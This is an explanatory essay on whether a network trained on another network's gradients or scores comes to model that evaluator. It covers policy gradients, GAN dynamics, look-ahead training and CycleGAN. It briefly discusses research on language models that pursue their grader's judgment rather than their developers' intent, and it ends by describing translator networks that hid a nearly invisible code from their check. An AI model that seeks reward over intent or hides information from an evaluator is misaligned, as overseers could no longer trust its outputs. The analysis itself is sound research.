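# Does a learner that follows an evaluator's gradient acquire a model of that evaluator?

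## Learning from an evaluator, and what would count as a model of it

Many machine-learning systems learn from another system's scores. The network being trained, called the learner, produces an image, a piece of text or an action. A second network, called the evaluator, scores that output, and the training procedure adjusts the learner's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to raise later scores. Developers use this method to make chatbots more helpful and generated images more realistic.

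A canteen kitchen has the same structure if a cook keeps a recipe card for soup and changes it after each batch according to a taster's reaction. The card corresponds to the learner and the taster to the evaluator. If the taster has studied thousands of customers' choices between pairs of soups and now gives each new soup a mark, the taster corresponds to a *reward model*, a network that engineers train on human or AI preferences to give an output a single score. If the taster has instead practised telling the canteen's soup from a restaurant's, and marks each bowl by how likely it is to be the restaurant's, the taster corresponds to a *discriminator*. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the discriminator learns to tell real data from generated data. Researchers usually call the learner a *generator* when it makes images or samples and a *policy* when it chooses actions or text.

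A cook who works with the restaurant-trained taster never tries the restaurant's soup. *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) points out that, similarly, only the discriminator in a GAN has access to real data, and the generator learns only from the discriminator's error signals.

After a few hundred batches the card has changed a great deal, and every change came from the taster. In one sense the card must now contain a model of the taster, because a taster with a different palate would have left a different card. But you can't use a card that reads "eight grams of salt" to predict the mark for a curry. A neural network is harder to judge, because it computes many things on the way to its output, and one of them could be an estimate of the score that the output will get. The question is whether following an evaluator's feedback gives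 a learner such an estimate, or only makes its outputs score well.

The difference can go unnoticed in ordinary use. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, observe that a language model pursuing its grader's judgment and one pursuing its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour, but differently where the grader is flawed or missing.

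### What a gradient carries

Feedback can give a direction for change, as when a diner tells a cook "less salt, much more thyme", or only a score, such as "six out of ten". Machine learning uses both kinds, and they differ in how much information about the evaluator they can convey.

In *gradient feedback*, the learner receives the derivative of the score with respect to its output. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels in three colours, that derivative is a list of 786,432 numbers, one for each colour value, and each number gives the rate at which the score would rise if that value rose slightly. Write y for the learner's output, θ for its weights, r(y) for the score and g for the gradient of r at y. The learner also has a Jacobian J, the table of how much each output number moves when each weight moves. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score with respect to the weights is Jᵀg, the Jacobian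 transposed and multiplied by the evaluator's gradient. The transpose converts a wanted change in the output into a change in the weights. With step size η, one training step is

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + η J(t)ᵀ g(t)

and T such steps add up to

θ(T) − θ(0) = η [ J(0)ᵀg(0) + J(1)ᵀg(1) + … + J(T−1)ᵀg(T−1) ].

So the total change in the weights is a weighted sum of the evaluator's gradients at the points the learner visited. The evaluator affects the weights only through these gradients, the g terms, so its scores elsewhere matter only insofar as they shape the slope at those points. The Jacobian then filters the gradients, so if the learner's weights can alter only the brightness of an image, only the score's dependence on brightness affects the weights.

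*Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (Domingos, 2020) applies the same decomposition to outputs instead of weights. For very small steps, a trained network's output equals its output before training plus a sum with one term for each training example. Each term multiplies the loss derivative at that example by a "path kernel", which measures how similarly the weights affected the outputs for that example and the new input during training. If the loss is the negative of the evaluator's score, the trained learner's response to a new prompt is its old response plus a sum of the evaluator's gradients at the training prompts, each weighted by the path kernel. How much each training prompt contributes depends on how well the network's gradients align, not on how similar the inputs are, as *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*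 (2026) stresses in its restatement of the theorem. Domingos covers plain and stochastic gradient descent but does not prove the extension to other variants.

The formula describes where the weights came from. Very different lists of gradients can add up to the same total, so the formula doesn't prove that the learner contains its evaluator, even though Domingos calls a network's weights a superposition of its training examples.

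A record of the individual gradients, rather than just their sum, would reveal a lot about the evaluator. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who can ask an unknown network for its gradient at chosen inputs. For a linear network, one query is enough, because the gradient is the weight vector. The paper's main theorem covers a network with d inputs and a single hidden layer of h ReLU units, which pass positive values on unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into cells, and the gradient is constant within each cell. The attacker searches along a line for two neighbouring points with different gradients and subtracts one gradient from the other, which isolates one hidden unit's contribution, up to its sign. If the hidden units' weight vectors are linearly independent, about h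 log h queries recover a network that computes the same function. An attacker who could see only the network's output would need at least on the order of d times h queries. In practice, *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks, reports that copying a small classifier of handwritten digits with 95% accuracy took 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 label queries.

A learner is in a much worse position than this attacker. It gets gradients only at its own outputs, and it adds each one to a running total without keeping a separate record. If all its outputs stay inside one cell of a ReLU evaluator, it receives the same gradient at every step, however complex the evaluator is elsewhere.

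### What a single score carries

Most reinforcement learning of language models uses *score-only feedback*, in which the learner receives just the number. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so there is no small change to a token along which one could take a derivative. The usual method is the policy gradient. The learner assigns a probability p(y; θ) to every possible output, draws one at random, and gets back its score r(y). The update is

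Δθ = η (r(y) − b) ∇log p(y; θ).

The last factor is the direction in weight space that makes this output more likely, and the training procedure can compute it without consulting the evaluator. The baseline b is a reference level, often the average score of several attempts at the same prompt, and the difference r(y) − b is called the *advantage*. The update makes the output more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

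Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, derive both this rule and the chain-rule one. Both are unbiased, so where both apply they have the same average. A learner that sees only scores therefore still follows the evaluator's gradient on average, and it can make up for getting less information from each sample by taking more samples. This can be much slower. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*, raised an image generator's aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster by passing the evaluator's gradient through the generator than earlier work had done with reinforcement learning.

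*LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article by John Schulman and others at the AI company Thinking Machines, gives a bound on how much information about the reward function a learner can get from each sample. In the update above, the direction factor does not depend on the reward function once the learner's history is fixed, so only the advantage carries information about it. If the advantage takes one of B distinguishable values, one update can therefore carry at most log₂B bits about the reward function. A pass-or-fail mark gives at most one bit, so the company's experiment with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each could deliver at most 320,000 bits. A reward model with 256 distinguishable marks would raise the limit to eight bits per attempt, which is still tiny compared with an image gradient with hundreds of thousands of components. Thinking Machines adds that the bound may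 hold only for policy-gradient methods, since an agent that also learned to predict its observations could get more from each episode.

The learner may not receive even those few bits. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that training slows down when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the learner is likely to produce. Even a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly can teach very slowly if its scores for the likely answers are too close together. The learner therefore gets information almost only about the distinctions the evaluator draws among outputs the learner already tends to produce.

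A learner that receives only scores can still have more than a crude model of its evaluator. The blog post *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning changes language models so quickly because the few bits of information it provides all concern the rewarded task, and because pretraining on text has already supplied nearly everything else. The post is openly speculative, but the arithmetic is sound. If a language model had learned a working idea of a million kinds of judge from its pretraining text, 20 bits would be enough to single out one of them. Its model of the evaluator could then be detailed, though almost all of the detail would have come from pretraining.

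### Two learners that output a single point

The smallest possible learner outputs the same point y for every input, and y is its only weight. Its Jacobian is the identity, so by the sum formula its displacement equals the step size times the sum of the evaluator's gradients.

Suppose this learner follows a linear evaluator in two dimensions, r(y) = w·y, with w = (2, −1). The gradient is w everywhere, so if the learner starts at (0, 0) and takes 50 steps of size 0.1, it ends at (10, −5). An outsider who knows the starting point, the step size and the number of steps can divide the displacement by 5 to recover w, and can then score any point. For example, (1, 1) gets 1 and (3, 0) gets 6. Without the step size, the outsider can recover w only up to a positive factor, which is still enough to rank every pair of outputs. The learner itself is only a pair of numbers and never computes a score.

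When the learner receives only a score, it has to output y plus a random offset ε. With the score at y as the baseline, the update is proportional to (w·ε)ε. Each step runs along ε, forwards if the score is above the baseline and backwards if it is below, and only the average over many steps points along w.

In the other toy example, the learner outputs a single number, y, and we compare two evaluators, −(y−3)² and −10(y−3)². Both peak at 3, but the second is ten times as steep. Each learner starts at 0 and uses a step size of 0.01. The distance to the peak shrinks by 2% per step under the gentle evaluator and by 20% under the steep one. After 50 steps, the outputs are 1.91 and 3.00. After 1,000 steps, both are within a hundred-millionth of 3, and nobody could tell from the finished learners which evaluator trained each one.

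The sum formula holds throughout, and it shows how information about the evaluator's steepness is lost. To move from 0 to 3 at step size 0.01, the learner needs gradients that total 300. The gradients start at 60 and shrink quickly under the steep evaluator, and start at 6 and shrink slowly under the gentle one, but both series sum to 300. The total therefore reflects the location of the peak but not its steepness. A run stopped early preserves more about its evaluator than one that converged, because the learner's position still depends on the steepness as well as the location of the peak.

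### Four tests

People who say that a learner "has a model of" its evaluator may mean any of several things. Four tests separate them.

A learner meets the *dependence* criterion if a different evaluator would have produced a different trained learner. The linear toy meets it because another w would have sent the point elsewhere. For the peaked toy, the result varies with the change to the evaluator. Moving the peak to 5 moves the learner to 5, but multiplying the score by ten doesn't change where the learner ends up. Dependence is a weak requirement, since even a footprint depends on the shoe that made it.

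A learner meets the *recoverability* criterion if an outsider can reconstruct this evaluator's scores from it. The linear toy passes only if the outsider knows where the learner started and that the evaluator is linear. For a real language model, knowing the starting point means having the *reference model*, the model as it was before reward training. If the outsider doesn't know that the evaluator is linear, the displacement reveals only the slope along one path. The peaked toy fails because the number 3 identifies the best output but doesn't determine the scores of the others.

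The *internal use* test concerns what the learner computes rather than what an outsider can infer. The learner passes if it computes a quantity that tracks the evaluator's score and that quantity affects its output. A network might contain a pattern of activity that rises and falls with the score but that the rest of the network doesn't use, so the test requires altering the pattern and seeing whether the output changes. Neither toy computes anything, so both fail. A version that draws ten random points, calculates w·y for each, and outputs the point with the highest value would pass.

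*Belief sensitivity* comes from Højmark and colleagues, who define reward-seeking in a language model by how far its behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader prefers. A learner passes if changing what it believes the evaluator wants changes its behaviour, with no further reward training. Neither the toys nor the ten-point learner has beliefs to change. New information about the evaluator could reach the ten-point learner only if somebody rewrote its w by hand. Højmark and colleagues note that a model can reliably earn high reward without representing reward at all, as both toys do.

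Passing a higher one of these tests does not guarantee passing the lower ones. For example, a language model might read a description of a grader that never trained it and act on that description. It would then be sensitive to beliefs about an evaluator even though its weights do not depend on that evaluator. The beliefs might also be false, in which case the language model has a model of some other evaluator.

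Recoverability needs an extra safeguard, a *specificity check*, because what an outsider recovers from a learner may come from the task or the training data rather than from this evaluator. For example, two reward models built by different companies will both prefer grammatical answers to gibberish. An outsider who extracts this preference from a chatbot can predict either model's scores fairly well, but has learned nothing specific to the one that trained the chatbot.

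In the linear toy, suppose a rival evaluator has w = (2, 1), so it agrees with the original (2, −1) about the first coordinate and disagrees about the second. An outsider who notices only that the learner moved to the right might reconstruct the score as the first coordinate alone. Over random points with independent, equally spread coordinates, that reconstruction has a correlation of 0.89 with both the true evaluator and the rival, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The full reconstruction, (2, −1), correlates perfectly with the true evaluator and at 0.6 with the rival, and this gap shows that the outsider has recovered this evaluator in particular. For real systems, the check means comparing the reconstruction with other evaluators for the same task, and with what the same method extracts from the reference model.

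*Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) shows why internal use needs the same care. In one task, language models got higher reward for words that a lexicon rates as positive. The researchers then trained probes (small predictors) to estimate the feedback from the models' internal activity. But any model that has read a large amount of text already distinguishes "great" from "awful", so a probe that separates the two after reward training could be detecting a distinction the model had before that training.

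### Where a model could sit

A model of the evaluator can exist without being in the learner. Actor-critic methods in reinforcement learning train a policy, called the actor, alongside a second network, called the critic, which learns to predict future reward. In the versions Pfau and Vinyals focus on, the actor improves by following the critic's gradient. The critic is literally a model of the reward, but it is part of the training procedure. Developers can delete it after training and deploy only the actor, which may contain no more information about the evaluator than the peaked toy does.

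There may also be no model in either the learner or the training procedure. If we train the peaked toy by nudging y at random and keeping a nudge only when the score goes up, y still reaches 3. Neither the learner nor the procedure ever holds a description of how scores vary, beyond the last score received. The procedure reaches 3 by rejecting the many nudges that don't raise the score, though the result can look like knowledge of the evaluator's taste.

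The four tests leave open where an implicit model ends and an explicit one begins. Recoverability alone seems too generous, since by that test a pair of numbers counts as a model of the linear evaluator. Belief sensitivity seems too strict as a minimum, since the ten-point learner calculates the exact score of every candidate and picks the best, yet would still not qualify. Internal use is the natural place to look for a boundary, but "computes something that tracks the score" covers everything from a faint correlate of quality to a worked-out estimate of what one particular grader will say.

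## A GAN generator and its moving discriminator

The evaluators in the toy examples so far never changed. In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the discriminator trains alongside the generator, so an image that scores well now may score badly a thousand steps later. A generator could benefit from a model of its discriminator, because predicting the discriminator's next change would let it adjust in advance. If gradient feedback ever produces such a model by itself, a GAN is a natural place to look for one.

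### The game and its equilibrium

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, compared the generator to a team of counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police. The generator G turns a list of random numbers z into a sample G(z), such as an image. The discriminator D takes a sample x and outputs D(x), an estimate of the probability that x is real. Both networks train on a single payoff,

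V(D, G) = E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))],

where the first average runs over real data and the second over generated samples. The discriminator's updates raise V and the generator's updates lower it. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) explains why this is a game and not an ordinary optimization problem: each network's cost depends on the other's weights, which it can't adjust. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of networks that neither side can improve on by changing alone.

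Suppose we freeze the generator and train the discriminator to perfection. If real data have density p_data(x) at some point x and generated samples have density p_G(x), that point contributes p_data log D + p_G log(1 − D) to the payoff. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives the optimal discriminator,

D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)).

For example, if cats make up 30% of the real images and 10% of the generated ones, the optimal discriminator D* gives a typical cat 0.75. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted D* into the payoff and found that the generator's loss becomes −log 4 plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two distributions and is zero only when they are identical. So the best generator reproduces the data distribution exactly, and the discriminator then outputs 1/2 everywhere.

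"Generative Adversarial Nets" proves that training makes the generator's distribution p_G converge to the data distribution, but the proof assumes that both networks have enough capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator step, and that the updates act directly on p_G. Real training adjusts a network's weights instead, and the paper's experiments alternated one discriminator step with one generator step. The paper also changed the generator's objective to maximizing log D, because early in training the discriminator can reject generated samples so confidently that log(1 − D) hardly varies and the generator gets almost no gradient.

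### What a converged generator encodes

At the equilibrium, the discriminator gives the same score to every image that the data or the generator could produce, so there is almost nothing in the evaluator for the generator to model. The generator encodes the data instead. If two discriminators with different architectures and training histories each reached the ideal equilibrium, their generators would produce the same distribution of images, though the generators' weights might differ. The outputs therefore fail even the dependence test, for the same reason that the steepness of the peaked toy's evaluator did not affect the toy's final position.

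Anyone who had both the generator's density and the data density could use the formula for D* to calculate the optimal discriminator at any stage of training. The generator supplies only the first of these, and the optimal discriminator may differ a good deal from the one that actually trained the generator. Goodfellow and colleagues also list the lack of an explicit representation of p_G as a disadvantage of GANs. A generator can produce samples from its distribution but not their likelihoods.

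Real discriminators have limited capacity, so they can miss some of a generator's failures. Data often fall into clusters, or *modes*, such as the ten digits in a collection of handwriting. In *mode collapse*, a generator covers only a few of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that such a generator can still do well against a weak discriminator because the functions available to that discriminator do not detect the missing modes.

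In *Solvable High-Dimensional GAN Dynamics under Structured and Mismatched Second Moments*, Bond and Doğan (2026) analyse a case where the evaluator's limits are known exactly. Their discriminator computes a quadratic score, so on average it responds only to second moments, the averages of products of pairs of coordinates. They trained generators on three distributions with the same second moments: a mixture of two classes, a mixture of four classes with different centres, and a single Gaussian cloud. The three learning curves, on a scale from 0 to 1, never differed by more than 0.0039, which was within the noise.

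So a converged generator can carry a faint trace of its evaluator, because it never learned the distinctions that the discriminator didn't make. Someone who compared the generator's output with the data could guess at some of those gaps. But the trace is ambiguous, since a missing mode may instead come from the generator's limited capacity or unfinished training. It also reflects what this whole class of discriminators can compute, so one could infer little from it about the weights of the particular discriminator that did the training.

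### One number on each side

Most GANs never settle at the equilibrium, so their behavior during training matters more than the theorem suggests. *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces the game to a minimal example, the *Dirac-GAN*, in which training can still fail to converge. The real data consist of one point at 0, and the generator outputs one point at θ. The discriminator scores any point x as ψx, where ψ is its only weight.

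In the simplest version the payoff is ψθ, the discriminator's score for the generated point. The sign convention is the reverse of the one above: ψx is how *fake* x looks, so the generator descends and the discriminator ascends. The payoff's derivative is ψ with respect to θ, and θ with respect to ψ. With a step size of 0.1, simultaneous updates are

θ ← θ − 0.1ψ
ψ ← ψ + 0.1θ.

The generator starts at θ = 1, to the right of the data at 0, and the discriminator starts flat, with ψ = 0. The discriminator tilts so that points on the right look more fake, and the generator moves left. It reaches the data at about the sixteenth step. By then the discriminator's slope has grown to 1.08, its highest so far, so the generator keeps moving past 0. The discriminator then tilts back the other way, and the process repeats in mirror image.

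Each step multiplies θ² + ψ² by exactly 1.01, so the pair's distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of √1.01 per step and reaches about 1.64 times its starting value after 100 steps. Smaller steps slow this growth, but Mescheder and colleagues prove that simultaneous updates move the pair outward at every step size. In the limit of infinitely small steps, they prove, the pair circles the equilibrium at a constant distance. Alternating updates instead produce stable cycles.

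More sophisticated optimizers don't help here. Most GAN developers use Adam, which adapts its step sizes and carries momentum over from earlier steps. Feng, Ou and Wang (2026) prove in *Understanding Dynamics of Adam in Zero-Sum Games* that Adam always diverges on payoffs of this bilinear form, whatever its settings. In adversarial games where convergence is possible, they find that reducing momentum typically lets Adam converge over a wider range of step sizes, the opposite of its effect in ordinary minimization.

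In the toy example, each generator step is correct for the current discriminator. All the trouble comes from the discriminator changing afterward, and the generator's update has no term for that change. Backpropagating through an evaluator provides no information about how the evaluator will change, however long training continues.

Mode collapse has a similar cause. Ge, Xia and colleagues (2018), in *Fictitious GAN*, illustrate it with a data source that produces only zeros and ones, where each network in turn finds its best reply to the other. Suppose a quarter of the data are ones. If the generator produces only zeros, the optimal discriminator gives zeros a score of 0.43 and ones a score of 1. The generator's best reply is to produce only ones. The discriminator then gives ones 0.20 and zeros 1, and the generator switches back. It never settles on the right mixture, because a mixture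 does worse against a fixed discriminator than producing only the top-scoring output.

In ordinary training, the generator takes small steps instead of making its best reply to the discriminator. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) describe each of these steps as a partial collapse towards a single point. They trained a standard GAN on eight small clusters of points arranged in a ring. The generator moved around the ring from cluster to cluster and never put much of its output on more than one at a time.

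### Differentiating through the discriminator's next steps

The remedy that Metz and colleagues propose is to give the generator's training a forecast. Before each generator update, the training program simulates K further updates of the discriminator. Write θ_G for the generator's weights, θ_D for the discriminator's current weights, and θ_D^K for its weights after the simulated updates. The generator then descends the payoff that it would get against the future discriminator, f(θ_G, θ_D^K). Because the simulated updates depend on the generator's samples, θ_D^K is itself a function of θ_G, and the gradient has two terms:

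df/dθ_G = ∂f/∂θ_G + (∂f/∂θ_D^K)(dθ_D^K/dθ_G).

The first, the *direct term*, measures how the payoff changes when the generator moves and the future discriminator stays fixed. The second, the *response term*, measures how the generator's move would change the discriminator's simulated updates, and how those changes would affect the payoff. For example, if the generator puts all its output on one point, the discriminator will learn to score that point lower. The response term includes that loss in advance, which discourages the generator from collapsing onto the point.

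Standard training uses only the direct term, treating the discriminator's weights as constants while it updates the generator. Computing the response term would mean backpropagating through the discriminator's optimizer, and the computation required grows linearly with K. In theory, the response term can also be left out when the discriminator has reached its optimum, because ∂f/∂θ_D^K is then zero and the term vanishes. Goodfellow and colleagues assumed this condition in their convergence proof, but real discriminators rarely meet it.

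The Dirac-GAN shows what each term contributes. Let the program simulate one discriminator step at a look-ahead rate of 0.1, so that the forecast slope is ψ + 0.1θ. The payoff against that future discriminator is θ(ψ + 0.1θ). Its direct term is ψ + 0.1θ, and its response term is a further 0.1θ. With the direct term alone, the generator's update is

θ ← θ − 0.1(ψ + 0.1θ) = 0.99θ − 0.1ψ,

and with both terms it is

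θ ← θ − 0.1(ψ + 0.2θ) = 0.98θ − 0.1ψ.

The discriminator still follows ψ ← ψ + 0.1θ. Each rule is a two-by-two matrix acting on the pair (θ, ψ), and because the pair circles the equilibrium, the size of its orbit changes at each step by the square root of the matrix's determinant. For standard training the determinant is 1 + 0.01 = 1.01, which gives the outward spiral. With the direct term alone it is 0.99 + 0.01 = 1, and the pair cycles forever. With both terms it is 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, so the orbit shrinks by √0.99 a step and has about 0.61 of its original size after 100 steps. (The orbit is slightly elliptical, so the exact distance at a given step varies a little around that.)

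In the cycling case, the look-ahead rate equals the real step size, so ψ + 0.1θ is exactly the discriminator's next parameter value. The generator's update therefore uses a perfect one-step prediction of its evaluator, yet, surprisingly, the generator never reaches the data. To converge, the update must also account for the generator's own influence on the evaluator.

In a larger experiment, Metz and colleagues stacked three handwritten digits in the red, green and blue channels of an image, which gives 1,000 possible combinations. They drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator, used a separate classifier to read the digits, and counted the combinations that appeared at least once. The discriminators were deliberately small, with layers a quarter or half the size of the generator's.

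| Discriminator size | No look-ahead | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter | 30.6 | 65.4 | 236.4 | 327.2 |
| Half | 628.0 | 523.6 | 732.0 | 817.4 |

Ten look-ahead steps multiplied coverage by more than ten for the quarter-size discriminator and raised it by about 30% for the half-size one. The results vary a lot between runs, with a standard error of about 75 on the 327.2. A single step reduced coverage for the half-size discriminator. It also worsened results in a separate test of how well generators matched a distribution of colours, where Metz and colleagues suspect that one step introduces oscillation. They had deliberately weakened the models that look-ahead helped, and they report that networks of a more usual size covered all 1,000 combinations without it.

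Look-ahead also improved a standard-sized model of small photographs. Metz and colleagues trained generators with zero, one, five and ten look-ahead steps, then searched each one for the output closest to a given training image. The ten-step generators came closest for 61% of images, and the standard zero-step ones for less than 1%. Samples looked about equally good in all four cases, but the generators differed in which images they could produce.

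I would guess from the toy example that less of this comes from anticipation than the name "look-ahead" suggests, but there is better evidence.

Metz and colleagues suggest that unrolling works partly by increasing the discriminator's effective capacity, since ten extra steps of training make it a better discriminator. To separate this effect from that of the response term, they returned to the ring of eight clusters and trained with and without the term. Training needed three look-ahead steps to become stable either way, probably because the discriminator was already close to its optimum. They then held the discriminator back by updating the generator five times for each discriminator update. Training with both terms then needed five look-ahead steps to become stable, while training with the direct term alone needed ten. So the response term helps when the evaluator lags behind the learner.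 Metz and colleagues ran this comparison only on the ring, so we don't know how much of the rise from 30.6 to 327.2 came from the response term and how much from a better-trained discriminator.

### Where the forecast is kept

Unrolled training contains a model of the evaluator, in the form of a working copy of it and its learning rule. But the copy is part of the training program, which runs it forward, differentiates through it and then discards the simulated weights. The generator receives only changes to its own weights, in the same format as in standard training. The copy resembles the critic in actor-critic learning, a model of reward that developers can delete after training.

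Developers usually discard the discriminator too after convergence and keep only the generator, according to *Generative Models* (2026). The finished generator takes in random numbers and outputs an image. It has no input that carries the discriminator's current state, and no later move to plan. In the Dirac-GAN, the trained generator is the number 0, which is the same whether or not it was produced with look-ahead.

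Thousands of forecasts during training did affect the generator's weights, as the extra modes show. The dependence test detects this effect, since a generator trained with look-ahead makes different images from one trained without it. But covering more digit combinations makes the generator a better model of the data, and an outsider can't recover the discriminator's scores from it. Internal use is harder to rule out, because a large generator might compute something like realism while producing an image, and Metz and colleagues examined samples without probing internal activity. Still, the look-ahead procedure doesn't particularly encourage such a computation, because the generator doesn't choose among candidate images. Belief sensitivity doesn't apply to the generator, because its only input is noise.

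Ge and colleagues propose Fictitious GAN, which trains each network against its opponent's past versions, whereas unrolling looks ahead to the opponent's future updates. The method is named after fictitious play, a procedure in game theory in which each player assumes that the opponent will keep mixing its past moves in the same proportions, and replies to that mixture. Ge and colleagues keep queues of old generators and old discriminators and train each new network against the opponents' average, so the opponent model is a set of saved networks. They prove that, with best replies and enough capacity, the average output of all the generators converges to the data. In the zeros-and-ones example, however, each generator keeps flipping between all zeros and all ones, and only the average over the whole series gets the proportions right.

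Whether such a memory helps in practice seems to depend on the details. On the ring of clusters, Metz and colleagues trained a generator against the average of several recent discriminators and saw no gain in stability. When they spaced the saved discriminators further apart in time, training became less stable. They hypothesized that the old discriminators gave inaccurate scores in regions where they had never trained, and that the generator moved into those regions because nothing was correcting the scores any longer.

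### Stability without a forecast

Including the discriminator's response in a generator's training can make the generator converge instead of cycling, but a GAN can also train stably without learning to anticipate its discriminator. R3GAN, introduced in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025), does so with a modified loss and without simulating future discriminators.

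The modification has two parts. The first is a relativistic loss, which scores each generated sample relative to a real one, using the difference D(G(z)) − D(x). Under the original loss, the discriminator only has to separate real samples from generated ones, often with a single boundary, and the generator can do well by moving all its samples just across it. Pairing samples effectively puts a boundary near every real sample, so the generator can't satisfy the loss while ignoring part of the data. This addresses missing modes but not cycling. In the Dirac-GAN the real point scores 0, so the relative score is still ψθ and the two parameters spiral outward as before. Huang and colleagues prove that training with the relativistic loss alone does not always converge.

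Convergence comes from the other part, a pair of gradient penalties called R1 and R2. R1 penalizes steep slopes in the discriminator at real samples, and R2 does the same at generated ones. Once the generator has matched the data, a flat discriminator gives it no gradient that would move it away. Mescheder and colleagues had shown that penalties of this type make ordinary GANs converge locally, meaning from any starting point close enough to the equilibrium. Huang and colleagues extend the proof to the relativistic loss.

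We can put the penalty into the toy. Subtract 0.1ψ² from the discriminator's payoff, and its update becomes

ψ ← ψ + 0.1(θ − 0.2ψ) = 0.98ψ + 0.1θ,

while the generator goes back to the plain rule θ ← θ − 0.1ψ. The determinant is 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99, as it was for unrolling with both terms. In fact the two matrices have the same eigenvalues, so the orbit shrinks at the same rate. The factor 0.98 has merely moved from the generator's update to the discriminator's. Someone who knew only how fast the pair converged could not tell whether the training program had forecast the evaluator or just flattened it.

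With both penalties, a generator trained on R3GAN's loss covered all 1,000 digit combinations. One trained on the classic loss with the same penalties covered 693, so stable training alone did not prevent missing modes. These figures aren't comparable with the unrolled GAN's, because Huang and colleagues used a different network and did not shrink the discriminator to make the task hard. R1 alone is enough for the local convergence proof, but training with only R1 diverged early, presumably because a randomly initialized network is too far from the equilibrium for the proof to apply.

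The full system did better than StyleGAN2, a widely used image generator, on photographs of faces. It scored 2.75 on the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compared with 3.78 for StyleGAN2. FID measures the statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Huang and colleagues also trained without momentum, which fits what Feng and colleagues later proved about Adam.

*Controlled-Minimax* (Luo, Chen and Zhu, 2026) stabilizes training differently, by treating it as a physical system and adding a controller that damps the motion and feeds each network's current gradient into the other's update. With this controller, the Dirac-GAN converges. After seven days of training on high-resolution faces, StyleGAN2-ada (a version of StyleGAN2 for smaller datasets) reached an FID of 5.46 with the controller and 7.81 without it. The paper's guarantee covers an idealized continuous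 process, not the discrete steps of the actual algorithm.

This method is closer to opponent modelling than R3GAN is, because the generator's update uses information about the direction in which the discriminator is currently moving. In the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's gradient is θ, so feeding it back with the right sign pulls the generator towards 0, much as the response term does. But this pull comes from a fixed coupling between the two networks' weights, and the program never computes how the discriminator would respond to anything.

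### How closely the two networks align

Stability is indirect evidence at best. A more direct approach is to measure how much the trained generator and discriminator have in common, which is possible in the model that Bond and Doğan solve. In this model, the real data vary along a few hidden directions in a high-dimensional space, with noise added. The generator has its own set of directions, which training is meant to align with the real ones. The discriminator also has a set, and it scores a sample by how much of the sample lies along those directions. Bond and Doğan track the overlap between each pair of sets throughout training.

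When the generator recovers the data's directions perfectly, its overlap with the discriminator is zero. The discriminator is trained to find directions in which real and generated samples differ, and they no longer differ in any of the signal directions. This is the linear counterpart of a discriminator that outputs 1/2 everywhere. Overlap is also zero when the generator has learned none of the right directions and the discriminator has found none of them either, so zero overlap alone doesn't show that the generator has succeeded.

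The overlap can also persist. In this model the generator learns directions, but the strength of its signal along each one is fixed in advance. Bond and Doğan prove that if this strength is far enough below the real one, there is another equilibrium in which the discriminator stays partly aligned with the generator. For example, with a single direction, a real strength of 2, a generator strength of 1, noise variances of 1, and learning rates of 0.1 for the discriminator and 0.01 for the generator, their equations give an equilibrium where the generator's overlap is 0.995 with the real direction and 0.89 with the discriminator. The generator's direction is almost exactly right, but its signal there is too weak, so the discriminator can still distinguish real from fake along that direction. Bond and Doğan don't establish whether such equilibria are stable, so training might not stay at one.

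The generator and discriminator have an overlap of 0.89 because both are aligned with the data. The discriminator's overlap with the real direction is also 0.89, and in every equilibrium of this kind the overlap between the two networks equals the product of their overlaps with the real direction. Their alignment therefore isn't strong evidence that the generator has acquired a model of the discriminator. The specificity check is meant to catch such cases.

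Bond and Doğan also trained the model on handwritten digits, with six ways of choosing the generator's signal strengths. After 120,000 steps, the overlap between generator and discriminator ranged from 0.13 to 0.98, where 1 is the maximum, but it was a poor predictor of how well the generator had learned. Two of the settings had almost the same overlap, 0.972 and 0.979, but their generators' distances from a reference set of directions were 0.90 and 1.58. Bond and Doğan caution that several of these runs had not settled, and a linear generator with a quadratic discriminator is much simpler than a modern GAN. Showing that a generator had acquired something from its discriminator in particular would require finding an overlap that the data don't explain.

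## An image translator that hides a code for its partner network

In a 2017 experiment, the learner was a network that turned aerial photographs into street maps. Part of its evaluator was a second network, which turned the maps back into photographs. The two networks trained together and became matched to each other well beyond what the images required, developing a nearly invisible code that carried details of each photograph inside its map.

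### Translating there and back

CycleGAN, introduced by Zhu, Park and colleagues (2017) in *Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks*, learns to translate between two collections of images without matched pairs. Each collection has a discriminator, as in an ordinary GAN, which pushes translations to look real. But a translator could satisfy its discriminator by turning each photograph into a realistic map of the wrong town. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a check that an image translated to the other collection and back comes out the same. Human translators use the same check when they translate a sentence from English to French and back.

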